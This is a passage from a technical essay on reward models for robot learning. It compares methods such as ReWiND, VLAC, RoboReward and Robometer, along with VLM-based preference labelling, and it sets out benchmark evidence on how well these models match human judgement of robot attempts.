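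Fine-tuning on only one of the two kinds of judgement made the robot worse than before. On apples, it succeeded 40% of the time when trained on thickness alone and never when trained on the overall look alone. The overall score covers smoothness and continuity but doesn't show where along the stroke the knife went too deep. The thickness judgement does show this, but it doesn't cover smoothness or continuity. The combined reward still depends on one person's taste and on weights that the researchers set separately for each kind of produce.

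### Can people still recognise better behaviour?

The first of the six conditions was that people can recognise better behaviour without specifying it. This still holds for robot foundation policies when people judge a single quality. Annotators could say which robot was quicker or cleaner, and training on their answers improved the policies. Lin and colleagues' expert could tell a good peel from a poor one without a formula for the knife's path.

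Overall comparisons are less dependable on long tasks. On the toast task, policies trained on them succeeded in 0% to 10% of attempts, no better than the 15% for plain imitation. On the table task, they improved on imitation, from 68% to 77%, when they had as many judgements as the freeform method. An overall comparison can therefore work when most qualities favour the same attempt, but it becomes ambiguous when one attempt is cleaner and the other more complete.

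The 2017 experiments largely avoided this ambiguity because qualities had little chance to conflict in their short clips, and the contractors' instructions ranked the qualities in advance. A household robot's attempt to set a table lasts much longer than those clips, and its owner has probably never ranked speed, formality and care.

When people judge qualities such as speed and care separately, their judgements do not show which quality matters more. Whoever requests the scores decides how much speed to give up for care, and may not be the person who made the comparisons. A quality that nobody names gets no score, and even a high requested score for care does not limit how hard the robot may press.

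## Building general-purpose reward models for robots

A robot foundation policy may attempt hundreds of tasks, and each needs a reward. Fitting a new reward model for each one would take too much human time. PEBBLE would need 21 to 35 hours of human answers for opening a drawer, so a thousand such tasks would take one person 10 to 18 working years. Developers also need to judge attempts for other purposes, such as choosing training recordings and noticing when a deployed robot is failing.

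A general-purpose reward model takes the task description as an input, so that one network can serve many tasks:

$$\hat y = F(g, e)$$

Here $g$ is the description (such as "open the drawer"), $e$ is the evidence (usually camera images), and $\hat y$ is the judgement. The same network can score tasks involving drawers and towels, and perhaps tasks that were not in its training data.

Early general-purpose reward models used an embedding model, like the one in ROVED, and based the reward on how closely the image matched the description. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots this score along an expert's trajectory, finds that it only partly tracks the expert's progress, and concludes that it is too coarse for handling objects. Developers now often train a VLM on robot videos instead, which requires videos labeled with correct scores.

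### Five kinds of output

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sorted 114 methods by the question that each model's output answers. Suppose a robot has to put three blocks in a box and has placed two of them:

| Kind of output | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | Not done |
| Absolute progress | How far along is the attempt? | 0.67 |
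| Relative | Which attempt is better? | Better than an attempt with one block in the box |
| Temporal value | Which stage is this, and what is still to come? | 6 seconds to go |
| Hybrid | Several of these questions at once | 0.67, not done, and better than the other attempt |

Freeform preference learning produces relative scores, for example, and RECAP's value function produces a temporal value.

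Developers call all of these outputs rewards, but they respond differently to the same event. If the robot knocks a block back out of the box, its progress should fall to 0.33. An outcome model's output will still be "not done". The expected time to completion may barely change if the robot picks up blocks quickly. A slow robot also has more seconds to go than a fast one with the same number of blocks in the box, so a policy trained on time to completion learns to work faster, whereas a pure progress score doesn't depend on speed.

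### Labels from the clock

Most large collections of robot data consist of successful demonstrations. The easiest way to score them is to assume that the robot gets steadily closer to its goal and use the fraction of time elapsed as a progress label. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network this way. The network receives the instruction and the first $t$ frames of a $T$-frame demonstration, and learns to output $t/T$. If the video is paired with an unrelated instruction, it learns to output 0.

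But a robot in training mostly fails, and the demonstrations contain no failures. ReWiND creates some by playing part of a demonstration backwards. From a 100-frame recording of a robot picking up a cup, the program might keep the first 60 frames and then repeat the last 20 of those in reverse order. The robot now seems to grasp the cup and let go of it, and the progress labels rise to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40. When the model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new simulated tasks, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.82 if it had been trained with rewinding and 0.56 if it had not.

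Labels based on time also let a network predict progress by counting frames, without using the images of the cup, if it is given each frame's position in the video. Zhang and colleagues therefore marked the position of the first frame only.

The network's output serves as a reward at every step, first while a policy trains on the recorded demonstrations and then while the robot practises a new task. On a two-armed robot, about an hour of practice per task raised the average success rate across five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person still had to reset the scene and signal each success. That signal added a bonus to the reward and ended the attempt.

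Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, also take their labels from the clock, but they score changes. Their model, VLAC, sees two frames and the instruction, and estimates how much closer to the goal the later frame is. For frames $i$ and $i+\Delta t$ of a demonstration, the label is

$$c = \frac{\Delta t}{T-i}$$

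which is the share of the remaining time that passes between them. From frame 20 to frame 60 of 100, the label is 40/80 = 0.5. Adding half of the remaining 0.8 to a progress of 0.2 gives 0.6, so a program can chain such estimates into a progress score. Pairs in reverse order get negative labels. Nearly identical frames get 0, and so do pairs with the wrong instruction.

VLAC also learns to detect when a task is done. Demonstrators don't stop recording at the exact moment of success, so Zhai and colleagues labelled frames from the first 80% of a recording as unfinished and those from the last 5% as finished, and left out the rest. Because the labels require no robot actions, VLAC could learn from more than 3,000 hours of human video and about 1,200 hours of robot data.

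In Zhai and colleagues' experiments on real robots, VLAC's estimate of the change was the reward for each step, and its "done" signal ended the attempt. A smaller version of VLAC acted as the policy, starting from about 100 human demonstrations. On four tasks, success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. The learning algorithm was on-policy, so a good starting policy and a reward at every step evidently make on-policy learning feasible for some short tasks, although *WoVR* describes it as impractical for VLAs on real robots. Training could still collapse if the robot went too long without a success. Operators prevented this by adding demonstrations and by restarting the robot from positions where it often failed.

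### One grade for the whole attempt

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) give each attempt a single grade at the end, from 1 for no relevant change to 5 for perfect completion. They chose this scale after tests in simulation, where policies learned faster from a reward model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous score and are easier for people to assign consistently.

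Most of the training videos are successful demonstrations, which get a 5. To create examples with lower grades, the method has a VLM describe a video and a language model write instructions that the video satisfies only partly or not at all. If the robot put a pepper in a pot, "place the pepper on the shelf" earns partial credit because the robot moved the pepper, and "clean the pot" earns none. The method also creates lower-graded examples by cutting successful videos short. A VLM then checks whether each grade fits the written scale and discards the example if it doesn't. The only natural failures come from RoboArena, a collection of human-scored attempts by robot policies.

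Lee and colleagues tested how much the constructed failures helped. On their whole benchmark, the four-billion-parameter model was off by an average of 0.85 grades with them and 1.45 without them. On the RoboArena attempts alone, it was off by about 0.8 either way. The constructed failures therefore helped mainly on the rest of the benchmark, which consists of demonstrations and altered versions of them. They didn't help on natural failures, at least for a type of robot for which the training data already included human scores.

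Another experiment measured how much performance is lost when a reward model replaces the person who gives the reward. A robot arm practised two tasks that the reward model had not been trained on, and received a reward at the end of each attempt. The learning algorithm kept the policy's weights fixed and learned to choose the random numbers from which the policy generates its movements. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

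| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to reason about robots, but not specifically on these grades. RoboReward recovered most of the benefit of a human judge on the drawer task and somewhat less on the monkey task. The human only judged whether each attempt succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show how well RoboReward would replace someone who also cares how the robot moves.

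### Robometer's three losses

ReWiND, VLAC and RoboReward all learn from numerical labels. Somebody has to assign those labels to natural failures, and the right number may be unclear. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it, chases it across the table and gives up, it is hard to say how far along it was at each second. It is much easier to say that the attempt was worse than one that succeeded. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) therefore combines progress labels with comparisons, which lets it use failed attempts that nobody has scored.

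Robometer's training dataset contains over a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms, including one-armed, two-armed and mobile robots. It combines demonstrations, videos of people, simulated attempts and failures from earlier robot experiments. The reward model starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a VLM with four billion parameters. During training it receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that the model cannot use length as a sign of quality.

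The developers inserted an extra token after each frame of the first video, from which small networks read off the progress and whether the task is done. Each of these tokens has access only to the frames so far, so Robometer can score an attempt while it is still going on. Another token, after the second video, has access to both and supplies the preference. Training adds up three losses:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{preference}} + \text{loss}_{\text{progress}} + \text{loss}_{\text{success}}$$

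The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy, with $\text{logistic}(s)$ as the predicted probability that the first video is better. Robometer computes $s$ from both videos together, whereas the Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two separate scores. The policy's reward is the progress estimate for a single video, so the policy never trains on $s$. The comparisons affect the reward only by changing the network that produces both $s$ and the progress estimates, and nothing in the loss forces those estimates to agree with the preference.

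The progress target for a demonstration is again $t/T$. Robometer divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and predicts a probability for each. A target that lies a quarter of the way from one bin's centre to the next becomes a probability of 0.75 for the nearer bin and 0.25 for the other. Robometer then averages the bin centres, weighted by their predicted probabilities, to get a single progress value. Using bins lets the model assign probability to both high and low progress when a scene could be either nearly finished or barely begun.

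The success loss trains the model to output 1 on the final frame of a demonstration and 0 on all earlier frames, with extra weight on the rarer class. Some operators kept recording after the task was over, so the developers looked at ten trajectories from each data source to estimate when the task ended.

### Making pairs without asking anyone

No one compared videos to train Robometer. A program builds the pairs during training, in three ways:

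- **Better against worse attempts.** The program takes two attempts at the same instruction, such as a demonstration and a failure, and marks the demonstration as better. If both have progress scores, the higher one wins.
- **Right against wrong instruction.** It takes videos of two different tasks and shows the model only one of the instructions. The video that belongs to the instruction wins, and the other gets a progress of 0 throughout, however skilful the movement.
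- **Forward against rewound video.** It takes part of a demonstration and makes a second version that runs backwards, or forwards and then partly back. The forward version wins, and the progress labels fall during the reversed part.

The developers tested Robometer on 976 new trajectories from three institutions, including some from three types of robot or hand that were not in its training data. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well its final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean it ordered 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. The two sizes of RoboReward scored 0.50 and 0.47. Trained on RoboReward's data instead of its own, Robometer scored 0.55, so its advantage came partly from the method and partly from the larger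 dataset.

Removing parts of the training shows what the comparisons changed:

| Training | Correlation of progress with elapsed time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts (Kendall's τ) | Average score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preference loss, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preference loss and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

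All three models follow successful videos about equally well, so testing them only on successes would give a developer little reason to prefer one. But the model trained only on progress labels barely separates success from failure. Most of the improvement came from adding the preference loss, before the developers included any failed attempts. Pretraining was just as important. A 500-million-parameter network without the VLM backbone scored 0.01, no better than chance.

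Better ranking also led to better policies. With Robometer's progress estimates as the reward, a real arm running π0 improved its success rate from 20% to 85% on one task in at most 45 minutes, while with RoboReward it reached 55%. On a task with two stages, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each success rate comes from 20 trials. Robometer also determined when each attempt or stage was complete, so people only had to reset the scene. RoboReward often gave the top grade when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

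Robometer can also select training data. Given unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot doing various things, it picked the 100 segments that best matched an instruction, and its developers fine-tuned a VLA on them. Across two tasks, these policies succeeded 4.5 times as often on average as those trained on the best competing selection. The competing methods also found recordings of the right task, but more of the attempts they chose were failures or poorly done.

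### Asking a vision-language model to compare

Rules can build pairs only from facts that the program already has, such as which recording is a demonstration. A VLM can compare two attempts without such facts. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed a VLM two camera images and a sentence describing the goal. The VLM first described and compared the images in writing, then used that text to choose the first image, the second or neither. The researchers dropped the undecided pairs, fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the rest and trained the agent with PEBBLE's algorithm.

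This worked at least as well as comparisons made with the true reward on six of seven simulated tasks. Asking the VLM for a score between 0 and 1 worked worse on every task. On the drawer-opening task, most of those scores were 0, and the reward model probably learned to predict 0 for everything. Christiano and colleagues argued for asking people to compare rather than score, and their argument seems to hold for VLMs too. Like people, the VLM was more accurate when the two images differed more. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same labelling to recorded data, so the robot doesn't have to practise while it learns.

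*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the reward model. Its method, PLARE, shows the VLM three frames from each of two segments and trains the policy on the answers with the loss from contrastive preference learning. Collecting 10,000 answers took about ten hours. Depending on the task, between 19% and 31% of the answers disagreed with the true reward, but PLARE still succeeded in 70% of attempts on average across four simulated tasks. The success rate was 78% with correct answers, 62% with a reward model fitted to the same VLM answers PLARE used, and 52% with imitation of the recordings.

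The effect of an error rate of up to 31% depends on where the errors fall. If they are spread evenly, the better segment still wins about 70% of the time, and with enough answers the policy learns the right order. If they are concentrated on one kind of pair, more answers only reinforce the mistake. Suppose the VLM cannot tell a cup held firmly from one balanced on the fingertips, and prefers the balanced one because more of the cup is visible. The reward will then favour the precarious grip. Averages hide such differences. When the task was sweeping a puck into a hole, VLM answers gave 66% success and correct answers 84%, but the two were about equal for sliding a plate.

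These experiments used VLMs from 2023 and 2024, so current error rates are probably lower. But better VLMs would still lack the information that the procedure leaves out. For three tasks, Wang and colleagues made the simulated arm transparent in the images so that the VLM would focus on the object. This helps the VLM judge whether a drawer is open, but prevents it from assessing how the arm opened the drawer.

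### What remains of human judgement

The third of the six conditions is that a person has watched the clips behind every comparison. The 2017 experiments with human feedback met this condition, but the general-purpose models do not. People still contribute, but earlier and more indirectly. A demonstrator performed the task, someone described it in words, and someone judged the recording good enough to keep. In some of the data, people also scored attempts by robot policies. The developers then wrote the rules or the prompt that turned this material into comparisons.

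The strongest reason to accept the change is scale. Comparing each of Robometer's million trajectories once would take 400 to 700 hours at the 2017 contractors' pace, and they were comparing clips of a second or two, not whole attempts. A program can also make new pairs throughout training with almost no extra work. It can use failures that developers would otherwise discard, and including them improved Robometer's ranking. For coarse distinctions, such as whether the drawer is open or the robot moved the right object, people would seldom dispute the answers the rules produce.

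The problem is that the rule defines what counts as "better." Robometer's rules never pair two fully successful attempts at the same task, so banging a plate onto the table can count for as much as setting it down gently, as it can with RECAP's success labels. A person comparing the two videos would probably prefer the gentle attempt.

Rules can also penalise good behaviour. A robot that backs away from a cup to get a safer grip looks much like a rewound video, so the model may learn to lower the robot's score. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that, conversely, real setbacks don't look like rewound videos. A dropped cup falls, bounces and rolls away, whereas in a rewound video the gripper carries it back to where it started. Similarly, they note that changed instructions teach a model to recognise when a robot is doing the wrong task, but not necessarily when it is doing the right task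 with the wrong destination.

When a VLM supplies the labels, its errors pass to the reward model and then to the policy. Wang and colleagues warn of this and suggest examining the policy's behaviour before using it where safety matters. The VLM that checks RoboReward's grades may share those errors and fail to catch them, a weakness ROVED also has. People checked every example in RoboReward's test set, which makes the measurements more trustworthy but doesn't correct the training labels.

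Condition 3 therefore holds only weakly. The reward model still learns from people's judgement that a task was done, but mostly not from their judgement of how well it was done. That may be enough to teach a robot to open a drawer, but it is a poor basis for teaching one to handle glass or work beside a child. Developers could add some of the missing judgement without redesigning the model, because Robometer's preference loss accepts human answers in the same form as constructed ones. A modest number of human comparisons between successful attempts would cover differences in quality that Robometer's rules leave out.

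## Checking a robot reward model against human judgement

Anyone deciding whether to use a general-purpose reward model needs to know how often its scores would match human judgements of the same behaviour. The most common test measures how steadily the score rises during each video of a successful demonstration, but it doesn't involve human judgements.

### A clock passes the usual test

Developers call this measure value-order correlation, or VOC. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) computes it by ranking the frames of a video twice, once by time and once by predicted score. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of frame $i$, and all $n$ frames have different scores, then

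$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose a model gives five successive frames the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The scores for the second and third frames are in the wrong order, so each frame is off by one rank, and VOC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The published figure averages VOC over many clean successes. It leaves out failed attempts and attempts in which the robot made a mistake and recovered.

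VOC is easy to compute because it needs no human labels. A model that can't distinguish a finished task from one that has barely begun will score badly on it, but a program that ignores the video and outputs the share of time elapsed will score perfectly. Liang, Lin and colleagues included such a program as a control in their benchmark, and its VOC was 1.000, higher than that of any real model. The program would give the same final score to a robot that put every block in the box and to one that threw them on the floor.

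One early use of VOC included a partial safeguard. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduced GVL, a method that shows a VLM the frames of a video in random order, so it can't simply count frames, and asks how complete the task is in each. When the researchers paired videos of 13 tasks with all 13 task descriptions, the matching description gave the highest VOC on nine tasks. The results were much worse without shuffling.

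Shuffling the frames keeps a model from using their order to judge progress, but the test still contains no failures. In a successful video, the positions of the arm and the lid change along with the progress of the task, so a model can score well by tracking any one of the three. Robometer's training variants, for example, scored similarly on this test but differed a lot in how well they ranked good and bad attempts.

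### Where human judgements come from

A better test requires real attempts, including bad ones, that people have judged. The main public source is RoboArena, which Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) built to compare robot policies. Evaluators at seven institutions used the same type of robot arm but chose their own scenes and tasks. For each comparison, a central server assigned two policies without revealing their names. The evaluator arranged the objects, wrote an instruction and ran both policies from nearly the same starting position. They then gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, said which policy they preferred and explained why in writing.

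The first study collected 612 comparisons. The evaluators also scored the other five policies on each task, which brought the total to 4,284 attempts. In 11% of comparisons, the preference did not match the progress scores, often because the scores were equal. In one pair, both policies closed a drawer most of the way, but one turned towards some plastic food first, and the evaluator preferred the one that went straight for the drawer. A reward model could reproduce the progress scores exactly and still miss that difference.

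RoboArena publishes its recordings and labels, and Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 10,783 attempts from 3,883 sessions as of July 2026. The data cover only one type of arm, and usually one person judges each comparison. A trained evaluator tries out every new policy before others can run it, so the most dangerous behaviour probably never reaches the dataset. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams left assigned evaluations unfinished, and that RoboArena's leaderboard now marks policies with few results. Unfinished evaluations are a bigger problem for ranking policies than for testing reward models, because those tests can use each judged attempt separately.

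People don't always agree with one another either, which limits how well any model can match them. They agree most on whether a task is done. In *PROVE* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict on 95.4% of 1,000 attempts by simulated mobile robots. They agree less on how well it was done. For *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators compared 200 pairs of videos in each of two settings, considering smoothness, continuity, completion and control of force. They were unanimous on 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80% in the other. When they split, two of the three still agreed, so two annotators picked at random would agree about 86% of the time. A reward model that matched a person on 86% of such comparisons would be about as reliable as a second person.

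### Three reward models and 723 tasks

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) used RoboArena's judgements to test three reward models: ReWiND, which they trained on a large collection of demonstrations; GVL, with GPT-5 as its VLM; and Robo-Dopamine, a fine-tuned VLM that also receives an image of the finished task. The test covered 723 tasks with two to six attempts each.

For every attempt, they added up the model's scores over time. They then took all pairs of attempts at the same task to which the human evaluator had given different progress scores, and counted how often the model put them in the same order:

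$$\text{ordering accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order as the human scores}}{\text{pairs with different human scores}}$$

If four attempts have human scores of 100, 60, 60 and 0, five of the six pairs have different scores. A model that orders four of those five correctly has an accuracy of 0.8. Random guessing would average 0.5.

The three models' accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.77 on picking up and placing objects. It fell to the low or middle 0.60s on turning objects to a new position and on pouring. Accuracy on tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard, was between 0.52 and 0.62, so the weakest model was barely better than chance.

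Adding up the scores for each frame may make the models look worse than they are. A robot that stays at 0.8 progress for 200 frames gets a total of 160, while one that finishes in 60 frames with an average of 0.5 gets 30. If the model scores more frames for longer attempts, the slow, failed attempt gets the higher total even though each frame's score is reasonable. The tool-use category has only 47 tasks, compared with 427 for picking and placing, so its figures are less certain.

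The test was lenient in one respect. It took the human ordering from the progress scores, so it left out pairs in which both robots got equally far but one was clumsier. Those pairs are probably harder for a reward model than the ones it included.

All three models failed to penalise a collision in a video from the researchers' own two-armed robot. The instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without colliding with the bowl. The robot lifted the lid but knocked it into the bowl on the way to the table, and the models' scores kept rising through the collision. In a second video, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some of them landed outside the plate. The scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising there too.

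### Is the problem a shortage of bad behaviour?

Tian and colleagues attribute these errors to the training data, which contain few recordings of robots performing badly. Recording failures takes robot time and may damage the hardware. Developers who train by imitation usually filter failures out, and companies seldom release them. ReWiND therefore learns from altered successes, GVL relies on whatever its VLM learned from the web, and Robo-Dopamine learns mainly from progress labels.

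To test this explanation, Tian and colleagues added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, in three versions:

- **Text only.** A language model condensed the evaluators' written comments into short descriptions of common failures on the task. This made little or no difference.
- **Text and video frames.** Each description came with images of a real robot failing in that way. Accuracy rose by about 8% on picking, placing, pushing and pulling, where failures are easy to see, but hardly changed on the more subtle tasks.
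- **Text, frames and scores.** The example also showed how the score should have changed over time. Accuracy rose by about 10% even on tool use and pouring.

No one had labelled failures frame by frame, so the researchers had to construct the scores for the third version. They had GVL score the same pair of attempts ten times, kept a set that ranked the pair as the human had, and used the scores for the rejected attempt as the example. With these examples, GVL lowered its score when a robot let go of a wiper, which it had not done before.

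The gains are useful but modest. Even a gain of ten percentage points from the top of the tool-use range would only have brought GVL to 0.72, the bottom of the range for picking and placing. The failure examples came from human feedback on the tasks in the test, so a developer with a new task should expect a smaller gain. The experiment didn't test adding the same number of successful attempts instead, so some of the improvement might come from seeing any scored example of the task.

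The many accidents VLMs have seen in web data don't show how a person would judge a particular robot's movement. The text-only result supports this, because even explicit descriptions of failures didn't help GVL recognise them in the images.

Another objection is that the models lack information rather than examples, because a camera doesn't record force, touch or sound. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these attempts without feeling the forces. But RoboArena's evaluators ran the robots themselves, so they could hear an impact or look from another angle. *R2S-Eval* supports the reply better, since its annotators watched the same videos as the VLM under test and still mostly agreed with one another.

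Others would rather have the reward model report its uncertainty, which avoids collecting dangerous behaviour on purpose. But a developer who has only examples of success can't measure how often the model approves of failures, and so can't tell whether its stated uncertainty is right. Another option is to write checkable rules in a formal language, such as "the lid must never touch the bowl". These rules are easier to debug than a learned score, but someone has to think of each one, which is the problem learned rewards were supposed to solve. Tian and colleagues expect rules and learned rewards to complement each other.

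Other experiments only partly support the diagnosis. Robometer's ranking improved more from comparisons than from failed attempts, and RoboReward's artificial failures didn't make it better at grading natural ones. More recordings of failure should help, but a developer also has to choose the right failures and a training method that uses them well. Reward models, like people, may find it easier to compare attempts than to grade them. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a reward model correlated with human ratings at 0.42 when it scored attempts one at a time and at 0.55 when it compared them in pairs.

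### Videos in which motion and success come apart

Tian and colleagues measured agreement on whole attempts. RRM-Bench-1K, which Liang, Lin and colleagues published with their survey in November 2026, also tests whether a model's score changes at the right moments. The benchmark contains 1,117 videos of real robots, of five types, performing 52 tasks. The robots were all running learned policies, and their failures occurred naturally. For each task, the researchers listed the conditions that earn credit, and annotators marked when the robot met each condition or stopped meeting it. A program turned these marks into a reference score that can rise or fall.

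Ordinary recordings contain few cases where the movement looks right but the result is wrong, so the researchers gathered such cases into separate test suites. The action–effect suite contains movements that don't achieve their purpose, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. In one video, a robot moves as if watering a plant, but no water reaches it. Six of the nine models shown for this video, including Claude Opus 5.5, kept or raised their scores.

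In the constraint suite, the robot handles objects competently but breaks the instruction, for example by choosing the wrong object or destination, or by doing things in the wrong order. When a robot dropped a product into the wrong basket, Claude Opus 5.5's score still rose to full completion.

The reversal suite contains successes that the robot later undoes. In one video, a robot putting books on a shelf knocks the shelf over after 19.6 seconds, and the reference score falls to zero. Five of nine models lowered their scores, but two ended with higher scores than before the shelf fell. A fourth suite contains videos in which the camera doesn't show the decisive evidence.

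The evaluation covered 27 models: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose VLMs, and one model that returns probabilities for fixed answers.

### Final scores pick out good attempts

The strongest models were good at judging finished attempts, but accuracy varied widely between models. On 28 tasks whose attempts differed in how complete they were, the researchers picked the attempt to which each model gave the highest final score. This was the most complete attempt 85% of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol, 75% with the specialised model Flora-Rewarder, and 38% with TOPReward, another specialised model. Choosing at random would have given 44%.

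Final scores also worked well for filtering. When the researchers ranked all attempts by final score and kept the top tenth, every attempt Robometer kept was fully complete. The share was 93% for RoboReward, 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40% for VLAC's larger version, compared with 47% for a random selection. These results apply to a strict filter. Fewer than half of all attempts were complete, so keeping the top 60% would necessarily include many failures.

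The researchers also counted how many failed attempts in the action–effect and constraint suites got a final score as high as a typical success at the same task. Only 3% did with Flora-Rewarder, 6% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% with Robometer, but 72% did with VLAC's larger version. The two suites had only 34 failed attempts, so 3% is a single attempt. These percentages show how often each model scores failures too high, which Tian and colleagues' accuracy figures can't show because they only measure order.

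### Most models miss lost progress

To test the scores during an attempt, the researchers compared them at one-second intervals. They used 17,381 intervals in which the reference score changed, and it fell in 1,702 (9.8%) of them. A program that always predicts a rise would be right 90.2% of the time but detect no setbacks. Because this makes overall accuracy misleading, the researchers used three other measures.

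Precision is the share of predicted falls that are real, and recall is the share of real falls that the model predicts. Suppose a set of videos contains 100 real falls and a model predicts 80, of which 20 are real. Its precision is 20/80 = 0.25 and its recall is 20/100 = 0.20. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the example, F1 is 0.22. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high, so a model can't get a high F1 by predicting falls constantly or almost never.

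| Model, using one camera view | VOC | Ranking of final scores (Kendall's τ) | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | none predicted | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
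| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |

The general-purpose VLMs in the table saw the whole video at once. When GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its score, it was usually right, but it missed three quarters of the falls. When it was instead shown two neighbouring frames and asked whether the second was better or worse, its recall rose to 0.355 and its precision dropped to 0.326. It ran at low reasoning effort and might do better with more. VLAC-Cut, which learned from recordings of failures and recoveries, had the best F1 of the specialised models but still missed most falls. Larger versions of the same model did barely better than smaller ones.

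VOC would be a poor guide for choosing among the specialised models. In 52 of the 153 possible pairs, about a third, the model with the higher VOC had the lower F1 on falls.

The test is harsh in some ways. About half of the falls in the reference score come at the end of a failed attempt at a step, when the score loses the provisional credit for that attempt. A model that never gave that credit has none to remove, but the test counts this as a miss. The test also gives no credit for a reaction that comes a second late. The more clear-cut events are therefore more informative.

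Robots lost something they had already achieved in 66 intervals, all from just seven attempts. Robometer's score fell in 55% of these intervals and the score from the larger new version of Robo-Dopamine fell in 68%, but VLAC-Cut's fell in only 15% and RoboReward's in none. In the 54 intervals after a robot put something in the wrong place, no model's score fell more than half the time. General-purpose VLMs that saw the whole video caught at most 6% of these intervals, though they caught between 12% and 39% of those after a drop or a failed release. Unlike a drop, which looks like a setback in any video, a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction.

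### Which uses the evidence supports

Filtering recordings for training is the best-supported use of a robot reward model. A developer can keep the attempts that a strong reward model scores highest and expect most of them to complete the task, and a person can check a sample. The filter will also keep attempts that complete the task with rough movements, so it shouldn't be the only check if the policy is meant to learn gentle movement.

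It is also reasonable to use a reward model to select the best of several finished attempts when the question is which robot got furthest. When all the attempts succeeded and the aim is to find the most careful one, a person should decide. A well-tested automated judge may already be as good as a person at deciding whether an attempt succeeded. *PROVE* agreed with the reference labels on 96.8% of simulated attempts, slightly more often than the two annotators agreed with each other. In 8,677 cases where it disagreed with the simulator's built-in success check, people who saw neither verdict agreed with PROVE 95% of the time.

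Using a reward model to monitor a robot as it works is much riskier. While the robot was making progress, the median specialised model still lowered its score 25% of the time. An alarm that went off at every drop would give a false warning about once every four seconds of progress. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, who developed Robometer, look for a decline or stall across a short window of predictions, typically five. This should reduce false alarms and still detect a spilled cup, but it can't detect a wrong placement if the score keeps rising. A reward model can therefore be one of several warning signals, but the decision to stop the robot shouldn't depend on it alone.

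A reward model needs to be most reliable when it provides a dense reward, which scores every step of training, because training pushes the policy toward whatever raises the score. Robometer and VLAC have both helped real robots learn this way, so a reward can be useful without detecting every setback. But the tasks were short, and people were there to reset the scene or intervene. The benchmark results don't support running such training without human supervision, and some failures appear only after a policy has trained on the reward.

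Whatever they use the reward model for, developers should test it on their own robot rather than rely on published averages. The test should include the kinds of attempt that successful demonstrations lack. *RoboValue* (2026), another recent benchmark, includes robots that carry on after a mistake without fixing it, robots that try to fix it and fail, and robots that finish the steps in an unusual but valid order. Two people should compare the same pairs so that the developer can see how often they agree. The test should also include the clock as a control. With 100 pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so a small test can rule out a bad model but can't show which of two good ones is better.

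### Agreement on behaviour nobody has judged

The fourth of the six conditions was that the fitted reward matches human judgement on behaviour outside its training data. The 2017 reward models had to generalise from human answers about some clips of one agent to other clips of the same agent doing the same task. A general-purpose reward model has to generalise to other tasks, rooms and robots, often without any new answers to correct it.

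Condition 4 therefore holds only for coarse judgements. The best models usually agree with people about which attempt got further, at least on simple tasks. They agree much less about tool use, wrong placements and lost progress, and there is little evidence that they agree about how carefully the robot acted. So the models are most reliable on the judgements people can make most easily, such as whether a cup is on the shelf.

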